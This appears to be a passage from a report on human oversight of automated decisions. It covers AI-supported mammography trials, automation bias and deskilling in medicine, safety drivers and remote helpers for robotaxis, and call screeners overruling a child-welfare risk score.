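People may have expected a more even mixture and begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, though the researchers consider this explanation tentative. In the uneven groups, the longer someone had repeated one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The participants were not experts and never learned whether their answers were correct, so professionals who know what to expect might do better.

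The learning-to-defer objective assumes that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases they receive. If accuracy does depend on the mix of cases, a system trained on people's answers to a balanced set will overestimate how well they handle the cases it sends them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, which takes almost no effort, but have not yet tested whether this helps.

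## Cancer screening with fewer human readings

A randomised Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women tested a form of deferral in breast screening, in which an AI system decided which scans needed a second radiologist. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. It is less clear whether radiologists who work this way for years could still catch the AI's mistakes.

Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, if they disagree or both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The second reader catches cancers the first missed, but nearly all scans are normal. With ordinary double reading, the Swedish radiologists found one cancer for about every 420 readings. *Viewpoint on the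 Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to keep up double reading easily.

### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI system Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the scan and what they saw.

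| Risk score | Readers | What the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | The score |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 or above (extra high) | Two | The same, with a warning flag and a standing instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. The researchers showed the score early so that radiologists would know how common cancer was among the scans they were reading, and would then raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Pesenti and colleagues proposed a similar warning about uneven mixes of cases, but MASAI did not test the effect of the score separately.

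A computer assigned each woman at random to AI-supported or ordinary reading after her X-ray. The women and the staff who took the X-rays did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Each of the 16 radiologists rolled a dice before every session to decide which group's scans to read, so that they could not choose the method they preferred. Women were included unless they opted out, and only 172 of the 106,106 who came for screening did so.

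| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Finding each cancer took about 181 readings with AI support and about 420 without it. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

The AI classed 655 scans as extra high risk, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women despite the instruction. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110.

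In the MASAI trial, the AI removed most second readings and also gave the remaining readers scores and marks. The results support the two changes together, but can't show that one radiologist without the scores and marks would do as well as two. The trial also covered only one part of Sweden and used one make of X-ray machine and one AI system.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Even if radiologists find more cancers with AI support, the AI might also cause them to miss dangerous ones. The main test of safety was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

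The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the interval is too wide to establish a reduction.

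Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. However, this percentage also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have surfaced within two years. Many may still have been worth finding early, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and radiologists with AI support found no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

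### Two readers and a late warning

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), kept both readers and followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. For each scan, a radiologist could choose ordinary software or a version with AI, made by Vara. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal before anyone read them. It also classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, but warned radiologists only after they had judged the scan clear.

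After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists using AI also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because this made consensus meetings easier. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The researchers checked their method in several ways, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of its authors worked for Vara.

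PRAIM shows how AI can save time without removing a reader. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged scans.

### Scans that nobody reads

Those quick readings found few cancers. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Reading all 154,891 of these scans twice, at the measured average of 39 seconds per reading, would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

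The figure of 20 may understate what a careful reader would find. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The gap could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software, but they may also have searched less carefully once they saw the tag.

In a Spanish trial published in 2026, Elías-Cabot and colleagues had an AI system label low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The abstract in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* gives a 63.6% lower workload across 31,301 women, and Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports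 that cancer detection rose.

The researchers ran ordinary double reading in parallel, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. This also let them see cancers that a radiologist had found but the AI had dismissed. A programme in which radiologists stopped reading low-risk scans would learn of such cancers only later.

Removing a human reader does not always save as much work as it seems to. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière pooled studies of different arrangements and concluded that sorting scans by risk roughly halves the workload. Replacing the second radiologist with an AI on every scan may just move the work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

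*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI routinely, and that AI-assisted reading in Denmark cut the reading workload by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5% while finding one more cancer per 1,000 women. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

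### When the AI is wrong

These results are averages over cases in which the AI was mostly right. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in their experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. To build confidence, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

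| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The drop does not measure how much worse they did than they would have without AI, because correct suggestions may also have raised their scores. The AI made far more errors than systems in clinical use do, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but it does not establish how often this happens in a clinic.

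*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment with brain scans, found a stronger protective effect of experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. The share did not change for very experienced readers, though each group contributed only 30 readings.

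Readers can also miss cancers because the AI did not flag them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The test contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the fall may not carry over to normal work. But the risk is relevant to MASAI, where a scan that the AI rates low-risk gets only one reader, who knows the rating. The interval-cancer results are reassuring because they include any harm from this.

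### Showing the result after the first reading

Letting the radiologist reach a verdict first can limit the AI's influence. MASAI did this only in part, initially hiding the AI's marks but not its score. PRAIM withheld the AI's warnings until after the first verdict but showed the "normal" tags from the start.

PRAIM's radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 late warnings they saw, just under half. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. This will become clearer as the researchers follow the women for two to three years.

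People who form an opinion before seeing the AI's can still give it up just because they trust the AI more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave.

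Another option is to hide the AI's result from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan that the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps all three opinions independent but does not reduce the number of human readings.

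None of these studies randomly varied when radiologists saw the AI's result, so they can't show how much delaying it reduces automation bias. But a delay lets the software record the radiologist's own verdict before the AI affects it. A hospital can then measure how accurate its radiologists are without help and how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

### Whether doctors lose skill

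The best-known evidence that AI weakens medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible polyps on screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, and compared those from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

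*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), or 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

The fall does not prove that doctors lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so another change between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the season, could have caused it. Three months is also a short time. And doctors used to the software's prompts might look less carefully when the prompts are missing, but readjust quickly once the software is permanently removed.

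A Norwegian trial tested that last possibility. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
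|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may be temporary, since they were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work.

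The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of them found polyps more often after the AI was removed, and three less often. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

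Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady after the software was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding polyps kept improving, while weaker ones did not change. Here too, ordinary learning over three years could have masked a loss of skill. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, which is a possible mechanism for such a loss.

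Together, the studies make it plausible that doctors' unassisted performance declines while they regularly use AI, but they give no good evidence that the decline lasts. They also provide little evidence about radiologists, whose work differs from steering a camera through a bowel.

### Saving time now and checking later

Radiologists' skill matters even if the AI is always available, because someone has to notice when it is wrong. It also matters when the AI is unavailable, as in the MASAI trial, where a software failure left 342 scans without an AI analysis and radiologists read them in the usual way.

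Cutting the number of readings also gives radiologists less practice. If a programme cut readings by 44% and kept all its staff, a radiologist who now reads 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800. If nobody read low-risk scans, radiologists would also see fewer normal scans and might become worse at recognising them. These effects are plausible, but MASAI did not test for them.

The design of MASAI may have protected its radiologists' skills. Because of randomisation, they did ordinary double reading in about half of their sessions, so they kept practising without AI. All but two also had more than five years of experience reading screening scans. A programme that uses AI for every woman would end this regular practice without AI, and would eventually depend on radiologists who had never worked without it. Bainbridge raised the same concern about the successors of the first plant operators.

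Researchers have tested few remedies, one of which is training in how AI works and fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The course did not fully protect doctors from the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show whether it did because it included no untrained doctors for comparison.

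Another proposal is to have people regularly work without the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to pilots who must sometimes fly without autopilot, but does not test the idea. The Norwegian trial comes closest to a test, since its doctors worked without AI for months and performed about as well as before. It did not compare them with doctors who kept using AI, so it can't show that the break preserved their skill.

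To give radiologists regular practice without AI, a programme could keep ordinary double reading for a random tenth of women. Based on MASAI's figures, it would save about 40% of readings instead of 44%, and could keep measuring how well its radiologists read scans without AI. But those women would get the less effective form of screening, and radiologists would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened across the whole programme. Practising on old scans with known outcomes would avoid this harm, but would take time that radiologists could spend on current patients.

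## Safety drivers and remote helpers for self-driving cars

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only seconds to prevent a crash. Companies have tried using safety drivers and remote helpers to keep a person available. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. A remote helper works in an office and gives advice when a car sends a request.

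A safety driver can prevent a crash, but only by staying alert while almost nothing happens. Remote helpers don't have to watch continuously, and a few dozen can serve thousands of cars. But they respond too slowly to prevent a collision, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself and recognise when it needs help.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

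| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down to where her phone was |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
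| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The system tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds but never correctly predicted where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating her as a new object.

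Uber's system delayed emergency braking for a second because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to step in, but got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the system did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

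The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off too. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

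Uber therefore depended on the operator for the emergencies that left the least time to react. Bainbridge had warned against this in 1983.

### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

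The investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The investigators ruled out fatigue. Declining vigilance over a long watch does not fit well either, because her longest look away from the road, which lasted 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into the trip.

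Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

Uber could have discovered the problem from the camera that filmed the operator in each car. But supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. Uber knew that operators used their phones, because in the 11 months to February 2018 it had identified 18 who broke the rule against it. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

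When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. The simulation and track test support keeping the emergency braking on, but the NTSB had no comparable test of the second operator or the camera.

### How long it takes to take over

Takeover time is the time between an alarm or a visible hazard and the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the average across these experiments was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 44 mph, roughly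 the Uber car's speed, a car travels more than 50 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Several conditions changed the average:

| Comparison within the same experiment | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing an alarm, compared with only seeing one | 1.41 seconds faster |

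The results for closed eyes and audible alarms come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers also respond faster in urgent situations, taking 2.25 seconds on average, compared with 3.95 seconds when there is little urgency. This is probably because drivers with more time check their mirrors and settle into position first.

In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for anyone to respond. Even an alarm at 1.2 seconds, when the system recognised the emergency, would have been too late for most drivers. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had shown that she could respond to an alarm, taking control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was about to stop driving.

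According to the NTSB's braking tests, full braking within 3.5 seconds of the system first detecting the woman would have stopped the car in time. An alarm when the system first detected her might have saved her. But the system had classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path, and an alarm for every such object would sound constantly, so operators would soon learn to ignore it.

Average response times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and these drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot establish how much warning is safe. Drivers can also respond quickly but badly, by braking or swerving too hard. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend 5 to 15 seconds of warning. Drivers may mistake a much earlier warning for a false alarm.

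A car can give that much warning before it reaches the end of its mapped area, but not when it has failed to recognise a pedestrian. A safety driver therefore has to keep watching even when the alarms work well.

### How a Waymo car asks for advice

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their self-driving vehicles use remote workers. The replies from Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, and from Waymo, Tesla and others give the most detailed public account. According to Waymo's letter, a request works like this:

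1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even when it is confident enough to continue.
2. Software assigns the question to an available worker who is certified to answer that type.
3. The worker answers, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and follows, delays or rejects it. In one example, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.
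5. The worker returns to the pool and waits for a question from any car.

An exchange between the car and a remote worker takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves its question before the worker answers. This is a form of deferral, but the worker is in the loop only when the car waits for a reply.

Waymo's remote workers cannot steer, brake or accelerate the car, except that specially trained staff can use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used this tool only in training. May Mobility's remote workers can't drive the vehicle either, but they can approve a manoeuvre that it proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour.

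About 70 Waymo workers are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly one worker for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is on the road, although Waymo keeps the exact ratio secret. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker is on duty.

Half the workers are in the Philippines. A signal typically takes about 0.25 seconds to travel between a worker there and a car, compared with 0.15 seconds for workers in the United States. These delays matter little because the car does not rely on workers to avoid collisions. If the connection fails, the car is designed to keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over.

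Waymo reports, from its own comparison, that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers the whole service, so it doesn't show how much remote help contributed. It also leaves out harm that involves no crash, such as blocking an ambulance.

### When many cars ask at once

One worker can serve dozens of cars only if few of them need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a worker to confirm it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

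Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They can easily handle 100 requests a minute, but if a power cut raises this to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits behind 600 others for more than four minutes.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing (SFCTA). Waymo said at the hearing that the surge also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, so the people trying to move the cars had trouble reaching the company.

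Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. More staff would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to move them in the right order. A worker who helps one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

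A company can also reduce demand for remote help by taking cars out of service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and does this if necessary. Having fewer cars on the road helps keep response times down but leaves fewer for passengers, possibly when a power cut has already disrupted other transport.

### Mistakes the car does not notice

Helpers who wait for a request can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't detect. The Uber car tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency. If it had relied on remote help instead of a safety driver, nothing would have triggered a request until it was too late.

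When a car has no safety driver, someone else has to notice its mistakes. In November 2026, California regulators declared Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Regulators acted only after several incidents, but their order stopped a whole type of driving instead of correcting one car.

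### Tesla's owners, monitors and remote operators

In privately owned Teslas, the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software drives while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with employees in the cars as safety monitors.

Tesla has since removed many of the monitors. In July 2026 it reported 380,000 miles without them and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By early September the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Serious crashes are rare, so this is still too few miles to show how often they happen, and Waymo's comparison uses 127 times as many.

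In September, Tesla also began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so nobody in the car can take over the steering in the ordinary way. The US road safety regulator said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that by October the regulator was also reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. If the claim is true, a safety monitor could have noticed the speeding, but a remote operator probably would not have unless the car asked for help.

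Tesla's remote operators have more control than Waymo's. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its operators can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill. This can free a stuck car without anyone having to fetch it. But remote driving is more sensitive to delay than giving advice is. During a round-trip signal delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 6 metres at 45 mph, which is a good reason for a low speed limit.

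The evidence on Tesla's supervised driving is disputed. Tesla says cars using it have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026, and argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven. City driving, which is harder, also makes up a growing share of those miles. Neither side's figures show how safe the software would be without a human supervising, because owners prevent some crashes by taking over.

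### What each arrangement demands

| | Safety driver | Remote helper at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant, even when nothing happens | Brief, when a car asks |
| Cars per person on duty | 1, or half a car with two operators | About 43 if the whole fleet is driving |
| Time to respond | About 2 to 3 seconds after an alarm, on average | Seconds, but longer in a surge |
| Who has to notice the problem | The driver | The car |
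| Main weakness | The driver stops watching | The car doesn't ask, or many ask together |

Remote help requires far fewer people and avoids long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly. It is safe only if the car can avoid collisions and stop safely without help. The Uber car could not, so replacing its operator with a remote worker would have saved wages without making the car safer. A safety driver is still useful while a car is in development, provided somebody checks that the driver is watching.

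Remote workers can also tire, particularly when a busy shift brings many similar requests, much as programmers develop approval fatigue. Waymo lets its remote workers log out for a break whenever they need one, and software reassigns their requests. This is easier than relieving a safety driver in traffic, but each break during a surge in requests makes the queue longer.

### Who takes the blame

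The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

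The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person may have had little control over what happened.

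The Tempe crash fits this argument only in part. The remaining operator had no control over Uber's decisions to delay the braking, disable Volvo's safety system and remove the second operator. But she chose to stream a show against company rules, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, so holding her responsible was reasonable. The stronger objection is that Uber faced no criminal charge, even though distraction was predictable and the company failed to guard against it.

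Owners who supervise their own cars do a similar job to safety drivers, but without the training or a second person to help. The NTSB had already listed driver inattention and over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause of two crashes involving partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

Remote workers are harder to blame for a collision because they aren't driving. Waymo states in its letter that its software is responsible for all real-time driving decisions, which leaves the company little room to blame a worker. Workers can still face consequences for bad advice, because Waymo immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake and requires retraining.

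Outsiders can do little to check whether this is fair. Senator Edward J. Markey asked for details of every crash or near miss involving remote assistance, and Waymo declined to publish them, citing trade secrets. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) criticised the industry for "a stunning lack of transparency", and he asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether an incident came from a worker's bad advice, the car's decision to follow it or a shortage of staff.

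## Call screeners overruling a child-welfare risk score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer a child-protection hotline and help decide which families the county should investigate, using a computer-generated risk score. They also have information of their own, whereas Waymo's remote workers can help only when a car sends a request. When a software fault produced wrong scores, the screeners often noticed that a family's risk was higher than the score suggested. It is much less clear whether they were right to overrule correctly calculated scores.

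### What the score predicts and who can overrule it

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first version predicted the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The county dropped the prediction about repeat reports in 2018.

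The tool uses county records of earlier child-welfare cases, court appearances, time in jail and other contacts with public services. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score in the household.

State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The score matters only for other reports, mostly of neglect, which make up about four in five. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe the rules, shown here as they have stood since October 2019:

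| Report | What staff see | Default | Overruling the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice without a number | Investigate | Needs a supervisor's explicit approval |
| Score of 12 or less, with no child aged 6 or under | A low-risk notice without a number | Dismiss | Needs no special approval |
| Any other | The score | None | Does not apply |

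The screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the score together and makes the final decision, so only the screener forms an opinion before seeing the score.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

During the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zero. If a family had been through three earlier investigations, the tool might have counted none and displayed a 9 instead of a 16, while a screener who opened the family's file would have seen all three.

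De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing staff wrong scores would have been unethical. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports that staff were free to investigate or dismiss, and found that most were the same as the scores originally displayed or close to them. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score was.

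| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports with a high-risk notice | 66% |
| Reports with a high-risk notice by mistake | 57% |

Staff were good at recognising scores that were too low. They investigated families who should have had a high-risk notice about equally often, however low the displayed score was. The share of these families they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, so they had not just ignored it.

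Screeners were worse at recognising scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. They also investigated most of the families who had wrongly received a high-risk notice.

Suppose 20 of every 100 high-risk notices were mistaken. At the rates in the table, staff would have dismissed 34 of the 100 reports, about 9 with mistaken notices and 25 with correct ones. A random 34 would have included about 7 with mistaken notices, so staff were only slightly better than chance at identifying them.

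A "correct" score here is only the one the tool should have displayed. It can still be wrong about a family, so dismissing a report with a correctly calculated notice is not always a mistake. The experiment mainly shows that people can catch missing data when they have the original records. It provides less evidence about whether they can catch a poor prediction made from complete data.

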